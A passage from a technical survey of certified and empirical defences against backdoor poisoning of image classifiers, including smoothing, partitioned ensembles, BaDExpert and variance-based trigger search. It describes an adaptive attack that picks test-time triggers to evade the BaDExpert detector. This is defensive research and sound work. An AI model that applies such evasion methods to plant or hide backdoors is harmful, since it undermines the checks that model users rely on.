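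### Adding noise to cover the trigger

Bagging and partitioning don't prove that adding the trigger to an image would leave a clean ensemble's prediction unchanged. A defender can address this with randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common prediction. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the clean and triggered images are hard to tell apart, so any classifier will predict each class at similar rates for both.

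For Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the largest possible shift in the share of any answer is

shift = 2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and d is the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives d = 1. That change can shift the vote by at most 38 percentage points with σ = 1, and by at most 68 with σ = 0.5. A useful guarantee therefore needs noise about as large as the difference between black and white.

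Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, applied this to backdoors. Their defence trains many models on the full training set, with fresh Gaussian noise on every image each time, and adds noise to the test image too. The proof treats the training set and the test image as one very long input, so the attacker's changes add up. If the attacker changes m training images and the test image, each by an amount ε, the total change is

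d = ε × √(m + 1)

Weber and colleagues tested RAB with real triggers, counting only triggered images that had fooled an undefended model. RAB gave the correct label to about 40% of them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to over 30% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It still misclassified most of the images. Removing suspicious training images with existing detection methods gave comparable results. No proof guarantees the accuracy RAB reached in these tests, and its certified accuracy can only be lower.

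When every model trains on the full data set, every model is exposed to the poison. BagFlip, a 2022 defence, combines bagging with noise to address this. Each model trains on a random sample of the data in which some pixel values and labels have been randomly changed. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, show that BagFlip's guarantee depends on how many values the attacker changes, not on how much each one changes. The guarantee therefore suits a tiny patch better than a faint overlay across the whole picture.

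BagFlip also treats the label as another pixel, so labels and pixels must have the same number of possible values and the same chance of flipping. For black-and-white digits in ten classes, it cannot certify anything against an attacker who changes labels.

### Limiting how many members a trigger reaches

A defender can also guard against the trigger without adding noise. PECAN (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) trains each member on a separate partition of the data, then uses existing verification tools to check whether small changes to the test image could change that member's answer. Poisoned training data can corrupt only a limited number of members, and among the others, the trigger can mislead only those that fail the check.

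Suppose 40 of 50 members vote for "dog" and the tools prove that 36 of them would do so whatever small trigger the attacker added. The defender has to assume that the trigger switches the other 14 votes to "truck". That leaves a lead of 22, which 11 poisoned examples could erase. Without a trigger, the lead would be at least 30, and erasing it would take 15 poisoned examples. PECAN's guarantee is certain rather than statistical, but its strength depends on the verification tools, because a member that resists the trigger still has to be counted as a vote against "dog" if the tools cannot verify it.

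Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024) divide the pixels among the members instead of the training images. Each member sees only its own share of every image, both in training and when classifying. A 3×3 patch covers nine pixels, so it can affect at most nine members, however many training images the attacker stamps it on. A lead of more than 18 votes is therefore safe against any attack confined to those nine pixels.

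Splitting the pixels among the members protects against many poisoned images if the trigger is small, while splitting the images protects against a trigger of any size if few images are poisoned. The simple form of pixel splitting requires correct labels, because every member trains on all of them. A reflection or a warp covers the whole image, so it would reach every member too. Pixel splitting also affects accuracy differently, because each member of an ensemble of 50 would have only about 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

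Partitions can also be combined with noise on the test image alone. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, do this with tools from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can change the result of a computation. If the attacker reaches r of N partitions and the trigger can shift a clean member's answers by at most t, the total shift is at most

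r/N + (1 − r/N) × t

If five of 50 partitions are poisoned and t is 38% for the trigger, the limit is 44%, so the leading class needs a margin of at least 89 percentage points. Without the trigger, a margin just above 20 points would be enough, so even a small trigger accounts for most of the required margin.

The members need no noise in their training images, so the defender can train them once and use them for any number of test images. The method also covers attackers who add or remove examples. Saxena and colleagues applied the same mathematics to DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to the updates to a network's weights. They tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

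### Combining sampling and noise in one proof

Earlier proofs each covered one kind of noise and one kind of attack. Rose and Oprea's framework lets the defender set four separate limits on the attacker: the number of poisoned training examples, the change to each of those images, the change to each label, and the change to the test image. The attacker can replace training examples but not add or remove them.

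To train each member, the defender draws a random sample of k examples with replacement and adds noise to the images and, if needed, the labels. At test time, each member classifies its own noisy copy of the image, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. The method reduces to ordinary bagging without the noise and to RAB without the sampling.

The difficulty in the proof is the number of possible samples, which is nᵏ. Rose and Oprea avoid examining them separately by grouping samples according to s, the number of poisoned examples they contain. If the attacker has poisoned m of the n training examples, s follows a binomial distribution. With Gaussian noise, the largest shift in the vote is at most

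τ = Σ P(s) × δ(√(s × ε² + t²) / σ), summed over s from 0 to k

P(s) is the probability that a sample contains exactly s poisoned examples. The attacker can change each poisoned image by ε and the test image by t. The function δ(x) = 2Φ(x/2) − 1 is the shift from the earlier formula.

The table shows this calculation for samples of 100 with 1% of the data poisoned. The noise has σ = 1, and the attacker can change each image by at most 1, the equivalent of one MNIST pixel.

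| Poisoned examples in the sample | Probability | Largest shift, no noise | Largest shift, noise, no trigger | Largest shift, noise and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 100% | 38.3% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 61.4% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 100% | 61.4% or more | 68.3% or more |
| Weighted average (τ) | | 63.4% | 28.8% | 50.1% |

With plain bagging, we have to assume that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of an ensemble member. With noise, a slightly altered image has only a limited effect, and the total shift falls from 63.4% to 28.8%. Adding the trigger raises it to 50.1%. Under the rule that the lead must exceed twice the shift, no image could have a guarantee, because the lead can't be more than 100%.

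A finer measure gives a better result. Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of ways to measure the difference between two probability distributions. The most useful here are called hockey-stick divergences. For any multiplier β of at least 1, they give a limit of this form:

share of wrong votes after the attack ≤ β × share before + D(β)

The table uses β = 1. Suppose that in a two-class task, 5% of members are wrong before the attack. With β = 1, the attack could raise this share to 5% + 50.1% = 55.1% and change the answer. With β = 5, D falls to 16.8%, so the share cannot exceed 5 × 5% + 16.8% = 41.8%, and the correct label keeps its majority. The defender can try every β and use the one that gives the lowest limit, so this method helps most on images where nearly all the members agree.

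With these divergences, Rose and Oprea exactly reproduced the existing guarantees for bagging and BagFlip. They also found that BagFlip's guarantee is probably too cautious, because its proof allows a member's output to depend directly on which training examples were in its sample, while real members are trained only on the noisy images.

### Results against small triggers

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. In the backdoor tests, the attacker could alter training images and the test image but not labels. Each altered image could be at most a distance of 1 from the original on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

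On MNIST-17, the task of telling 1s from 7s, RAB certified almost nothing beyond 0.5% poisoning, while the new method kept more than 45% certified accuracy at 2%. The difference comes from how many poisoned images each model trains on. At 2%, the training set contains 260 poisoned images. RAB trains on all of them, for a total change of about 16, while a sample of 100 images contains two of them on average, for a total change of about 1.7.

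RAB's limit is much lower than 0.5%. Even if all 10,000 models agreed, the standard guarantee for Gaussian noise would cover a total change of about three times σ. With σ = 1, that is enough for the trigger and seven altered training images, or 0.05% of the data. At the lowest poisoning rate in the comparison, one of RAB's two noise levels gave a certified accuracy of 95.9% on MNIST-17, but less on the larger data sets, with 74.1% on full MNIST and 18.4% on CIFAR-10. At the next higher rate, all three were zero.

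A certified accuracy of 45% is clearly better than RAB's, but it is still poor. A program that answered "1" for every picture would be right on about half of the MNIST-17 test images, and because poison could not change its answers, its certified accuracy would be about 50% at any poisoning rate. The ensemble is much more useful than that program when there is no attack, and many of its uncertified answers may survive a real one. But at 2% poisoning, certified accuracy alone is no reason to prefer the ensemble.

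The certified triggers are also tiny. On MNIST, the attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, or change every pixel by about nine of its 255 brightness levels. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel as one of the triggers in their first experiments, but they also changed the labels, which the attacker cannot do in these backdoor tests. On CIFAR-10, turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values and gives a distance of 1.7, more than three times the limit. A 3×3 patch can reach 5.2, about ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, an overlay across the whole picture could change each colour value by only about two levels.

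The visible patches, reflections and warps in most backdoor experiments are therefore likely to fall well outside the guarantee. Raising the limit tenfold would take about ten times as much noise for the same protection, which would make the pictures unrecognisable. For a large patch, a defender would do better with plain bagging, whose guarantee does not depend on the size of the trigger. The defender can then test whether the ensemble still recognises pictures carrying a given patch, as Liu and colleagues did. Noise is useful against very small triggers that the defender cannot anticipate.

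### When noise is worth its cost

Noise makes each member less accurate, which reduces the lead that the guarantee depends on. Rose and Oprea measured this loss of accuracy in experiments where the attacker altered training images but left the labels and the test image alone. In their experiments, plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noise when there was no attack.

Under attack, noise helped only when the changes to the images were small. On MNIST, with σ = 0.5 and samples of 100, the ensemble tolerated substantially more poisoned images than plain bagging when the attacker could change each image by a distance of 1. At a distance of 2, the advantage had almost disappeared. This is because, under the formula for Gaussian noise, one poisoned image in a sample can shift the vote by up to 68% at a distance of 1, but by up to 95% at a distance of 2, which is close to the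 full control that plain bagging assumes. More noise would reduce the shift, but the members would learn less.

Gaussian noise generally worked best, but the best type of noise depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value in a range, was competitive only when the limit on the attacker applied to the sum of the changes to all pixels and the poisoning rate was below about 1.2%. Under the same limit, Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, did slightly better than Gaussian noise at poisoning rates of 1.5% or more.

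Noise on the labels is riskier than noise on the pixels. A network can often recognise a picture when all of its hundreds of pixel values are slightly wrong, but each training image has only one label. Rose and Oprea kept each label with a probability of 90% and otherwise replaced it at random. This improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks, and plain bagging was better with ten classes. On the two-class task MNIST-17, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the guarantee to attacks on 3.5% of the training set.

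These comparisons support adding noise when the task is easy and the attacker can make only faint changes, and using smaller samples without noise otherwise. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand the balance between sampling and noise very well, so a better combination may exist.

The method also takes a lot of computation. In the MNIST backdoor tests, each of the 10,000 members trained on 300 images for 200 passes. Each pass across the ensemble processed three million images, 50 times as many as the full training set contains. The members are small and can train in parallel, but all 10,000 also have to classify each new picture. A defender could use fewer members, but the estimates of the vote would be less certain and the certified radius would therefore be smaller. Using existing image features would make the members more accurate and reduce the computation they need, but Rose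 and Oprea trained all of theirs from scratch, so it is still unknown how much noise such members could tolerate.

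## Using disagreement between models to detect triggers

Ensembles trained on small or noisy samples lose accuracy because models trained on little data choose the label. A defender can avoid this by letting one fully trained model choose the label and using other models only to check it. If models that should agree about an image disagree, the defender refuses to classify it or removes it from the training set. The effect on clean accuracy depends on how often the check flags clean images.

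### Isolating the backdoor in one model

In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) developed a check that a defender can run with a finished model and a small set of clean images. The defender makes two altered copies of the model.

The first copy, called the backdoor expert, trains on clean images that are deliberately mislabeled as the next class in the list. One pass at a low learning rate lowers clean accuracy by about 50 points but leaves the attack success rate almost unchanged, probably because clean images barely activate the neurons that respond to the trigger. A higher learning rate erases the backdoor too.

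The other copy, the auxiliary model, trains on the same images with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. For each new image, the defender takes the original model's label and compares the scores that the two copies give it:

ratio = a / b

Here a is the auxiliary model's score for the label the original model predicts, and b is the expert's score for the same label. The defender rejects the image if the ratio a/b is below a threshold. Suppose the original model labels a triggered dog "truck". The expert gives "truck" 0.95 and the auxiliary model gives it 0.10, so the ratio is 0.11. For a clean dog that the original model labels "dog", the expert might give "dog" 0.20 and the auxiliary model 0.90, a ratio of 4.5.

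If both scores were accurate probabilities, this ratio would be the best possible test, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Network scores are rarely that accurate, so Xie and colleagues use a modified version:

score = the smaller of a / (γ × b) and (1 − b) / (γ − a)

They set γ to 0.5 and replace γ − a with a tiny positive number if a is larger than γ. The modified score is low if the auxiliary model's score is close to zero, or if the expert's score is close to one and the auxiliary model's is below 0.5.

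The main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 clean images. The team reports 17 attacks in the abstract but tested 12 ordinary attacks and seven designed to evade the check. The table shows averages for the 12 ordinary attacks. STRIP, another detector, blends each image with clean ones and checks whether the label stays suspiciously stable.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
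| None | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 29.6% | 92.8% |
| NAD | 6.7% | 86.1% |
| STRIP | 48.7% | 83.9% |
| BaDExpert | 5.1% | 92.3% |

NAD had nearly as low an ASR but lost seven points of clean accuracy. BaDExpert avoids most of that loss because the original model still chooses the label. Its auxiliary model is only about 80% accurate, but its mistakes matter only when they cause a false alarm.

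The check also worked on larger images. For five backdoored ImageNet models, the ASR fell from at least 92% to below 5%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. It did much worse in the CIFAR-100 tests by Abad and colleagues.

A low ASR also means less here than it does for a repaired model. Rejecting a triggered stop sign prevents the classifier from labelling it a speed-limit sign, but the car still doesn't identify it as a stop sign, so an attacker who only wants the sign to go unrecognised has succeeded.

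### What the auxiliary model adds

Xie and colleagues measured each copy's contribution using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 50%, and BaDExpert averaged 99.0% over the 12 attacks.

On one attack, a faint overlay across the whole picture, the expert alone had an AUROC of 96.8%, the auxiliary model alone 96.4%, and the two together 99.2%. The expert was already a good detector, but adding the auxiliary model cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.2% to 0.8%. With fewer than 1,000 clean images, the auxiliary model's AUROC fell below 90%, while the expert's stayed around 95%.

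Another experiment replaced the auxiliary model with models repaired by other methods, and covered all 12 attacks.

| Repaired model | Average AUROC alone | Average AUROC with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| NAD | 97.0% | 98.8% |

The expert helped most when the repair had failed, but it did not help against every attack. On ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, adding the expert lowered the NAD model's AUROC from 98.0% to 95.1%. The experiment does not show how the expert would perform alone on the other 11 attacks, so its average contribution is unknown.

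Both copies come from the same backdoored network, so they don't have the independent errors that voting requires. The check works because the defender has pushed them in opposite directions.

### Triggers that evade the comparison

The most damaging attack used a different trigger at test time than in training. An attacker who supplied the model can make their own backdoor expert, then search the triggers that work on the original model for one that doesn't work on the expert.

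In the main text, Xie and colleagues report an average AUROC of 87.0% against this attack for a model with a patch backdoor. In the appendix, they report 57.6% for a model with a blended backdoor, which is close to guessing. These averages include weak versions of the attack. For the blended backdoor, the strongest version had an ASR of 96.7% before the defence. The check's AUROC against it was 36.4%, which means it tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones.

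The attacker needs a larger trigger to do this, but not a very large one. Its mask was equivalent to 59 fully covered pixels out of 1,024, slightly fewer than the 64 in the 8×8 patch used in one of the ordinary attacks.

Other attempts at evasion reduced detection less. AUROC was 92.3% for a natural trigger in a clean model and 95.5% for an attack in which every class had a different target. Making the trigger fainter at test time lowered the ASR faster than it lowered detection. A shortage of clean images hurt detection more. AUROC against the faint overlay fell to 72.9% when only 100 clean images were available.

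A defender could instead compare models from separate sources, so that an attacker who supplied one could not easily test an attack on the other. *Lie Detector* (2025) takes two independently trained models and searches for a mask and pattern that make their responses differ, as a first screen for a backdoor in either. Triggers that work on both suppliers' models would weaken this signal.

### What a false alarm costs

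Xie and colleagues count each rejected clean image as an error, so rejections lower clean accuracy. They set BaDExpert's threshold to reject 1% of clean images. If the classifier is as accurate on those images as on the rest, accuracy should fall from 93.2% to 93.2% × 0.99 = 92.3%, which matches the table. STRIP's threshold rejected 10%, and the same calculation gives its 83.9%. The difference in clean accuracy between the two detectors therefore comes from their thresholds. BaDExpert is still clearly better, because it stopped more attacks with a tenth as many false alarms.

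Suppose the false alarm rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 clean images, the original model classifies 9,320 correctly, and the check rejects 500. If the rejected images are typical, the model classified 466 of them correctly, and clean accuracy falls to 88.5%. If the check rejects only images that the model misclassified, accuracy stays at 93.2%. If it rejects only images that the model classified correctly, accuracy falls to 88.2%.

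A loss of nearly five points is more than most voting ensembles gain. Ju and colleagues' hard vote, for example, was less than two points more accurate than its members. Using the auxiliary model's label for rejected images would probably recover little of the lost accuracy. The check tends to reject an image when the auxiliary model gives the original label a low score, so if the original label was right, the auxiliary model's own choice is usually wrong.

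A person could review the rejected images, but most would be clean. If one image in 1,000 carries a trigger, 10,000 images include ten with triggers. Even a check that catches all ten would also reject about 500 clean images, so only about 2% of the rejected images would carry a trigger.

### Simple models that search the training data

A defender who has the training set can look for the trigger there. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) describes a way to do this without any images known to be clean. The method trains a network with only one or two convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for small patterns). This network is too simple to classify ordinary photographs well, but it can learn a fixed trigger.

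For each class, the method takes the 20 correctly classified images that the network scored highest, which are the most likely to be poisoned. It finds the pixel with the most influence on those scores and tests whether that pixel matters equally in the images the network scored lowest. If the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level, the class is suspect.

They then reconstruct the trigger from pixels that strongly affect the score and vary little across the 20 images. They use variance because the background changes from one photograph to the next, while a fixed trigger stays nearly the same. They paste the reconstructed trigger onto images from other classes and keep it only if enough of the predictions change to the suspect class. Finally, they train a small detector for each remaining trigger and use it to find the poisoned images.

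The simple network has to be complex enough to learn the trigger but too simple to learn the real classes, and the right size depends on the attack. Aseervatham and colleagues therefore run the search with three networks of different sizes and flag a class if any one of them finds a trigger. They considered requiring a majority, but chose this rule to reduce the number of missed attacks. A majority rule would miss a trigger that only one of the three networks is the right size to learn. For each flagged class, they keep only the trigger from the network with the best combination of low accuracy and high ASR.

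They poisoned 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The table shows average F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that the defence flags.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque trigger, one target class | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Blended trigger, one target class | 96.3% | 91.6% |
| Opaque triggers, every class a target | 93.6% | 66.5% |
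| Blended triggers, every class a target | 73.3% | 17.2% |

The method fails on Tiny ImageNet when faint triggers target every class. F1 was 9.2% with triggers at 20% opacity and zero at 10%. The method also assumes that the trigger stays in one place, and Aseervatham and colleagues leave moving triggers for future work.

They do not report results for a single simple network or for a majority rule, so the benefit of using three networks is untested. They also do not report clean accuracy or ASR for a classifier trained on the cleaned data, and F1 is a poor substitute. In a training set with 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, an F1 of 99.3% could mean that the defence found all the poison and wrongly removed about 70 clean images, which would hardly matter. It could also mean that it removed no clean images but missed about 70 poisoned ones, nearly enough for the attack by Turner and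 colleagues to work.

### One alarm or a majority

Raising the alarm when fewer models flag an image catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. If m models each have a false alarm rate f and make independent errors, raising the alarm when any of them flags an image gives a false alarm rate of 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. The table shows three models that each flag 5% of clean images and miss 30% of triggered ones.

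| Rule | False alarms | Missed triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| All three | 0.01% | 65.7% |

False alarms on typical images would lower a model's clean accuracy from 93.2% to 79.9% under the any-model rule and to 92.5% under the majority rule. Using the any-model rule to check new images therefore substantially reduces clean accuracy unless each model's false alarm rate is very low.

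Detection is safer when a later step can dismiss false alarms, as in the variance-based defence. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so using three networks requires up to 600 tests. At the 1% level, about six would flag a class by chance even if none were poisoned. Pasting the reconstructed trigger onto other images should then rule out most of these false alarms.

Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, used much weaker individual models. They asked five vision-language models, which can answer written questions about pictures, whether each image contained a suspicious sticker, make-up or other artefact, and flagged the image if at least three answered yes. On photographs of celebrities, the worst model wrongly flagged 47.8% of clean images, so flagging an image whenever any model did would have given at least that false-alarm rate. Majority voting wrongly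 flagged 5.6%. On CIFAR-10, one model missed every triggered image, but majority voting caught them all.

The vote protected against a bad choice of model, but it never beat the best one. On the celebrity photographs, GPT-4.1 alone made no mistakes. The tests were also small. The CIFAR-10 sample contained only ten triggered images, and catching all ten is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 26%.

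A majority vote prevents fewer false alarms when the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011) describes using three different learning algorithms to find wrong labels, where an algorithm flags an example if its prediction differs from the example's label. On satellite data with labelling errors added at a nominal rate of 5%, a single algorithm wrongly discarded 18% of the good examples. If all three had that rate and made independent errors, a majority rule would discard about 9% and a unanimous rule 0.6%. The actual figures were 16% and 6%, because the algorithms tended to misclassify the same unusual examples.

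### Removing good training data

Wrongly removing a training image usually does less harm than rejecting a new one, because the classifier can learn from similar images that remain. With 45,000 clean images, a 5% false alarm rate removes 2,250. Each class loses 225 of its 4,500 images if the removals are spread evenly over ten classes, but a single class loses half its images if they all come from it.

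The loss of accuracy varied between datasets in Brodley and Friedl's experiments. Without added labelling errors, majority filtering lowered the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, from 87.3% to 87.2% on the satellite data and from 96.2% to 94.6% on outdoor scenes. Yet in the tests with added errors, the filter discarded a smaller share of good examples from the outdoor scenes than from the satellite data. Requiring a unanimous vote to discard an example reduced the loss on the outdoor scenes to 0.4 points.

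Filtering helped when there were more errors to remove. On the satellite data with a nominal error rate of 20%, the classifier's accuracy was 76.5% without a filter, 82.8% with a unanimous filter and 85.0% with a majority filter. When the three algorithms used for filtering were instead trained on the unfiltered data and voted on the answer, accuracy was 80.1%, lower than with either filter.

A defender has more reason to accept false alarms when looking for poisoned images than when looking for ordinary labelling errors. Removing half of the random errors roughly halves the problem, but half of the poisoned images may still be enough to plant a backdoor that works nearly every time. This supports using the any-model rule to search training data, provided that a later step can dismiss false alarms. However, a filter that looks only for wrong labels would be unlikely to flag the poisoned images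 in a clean-label attack, because their labels are correct.
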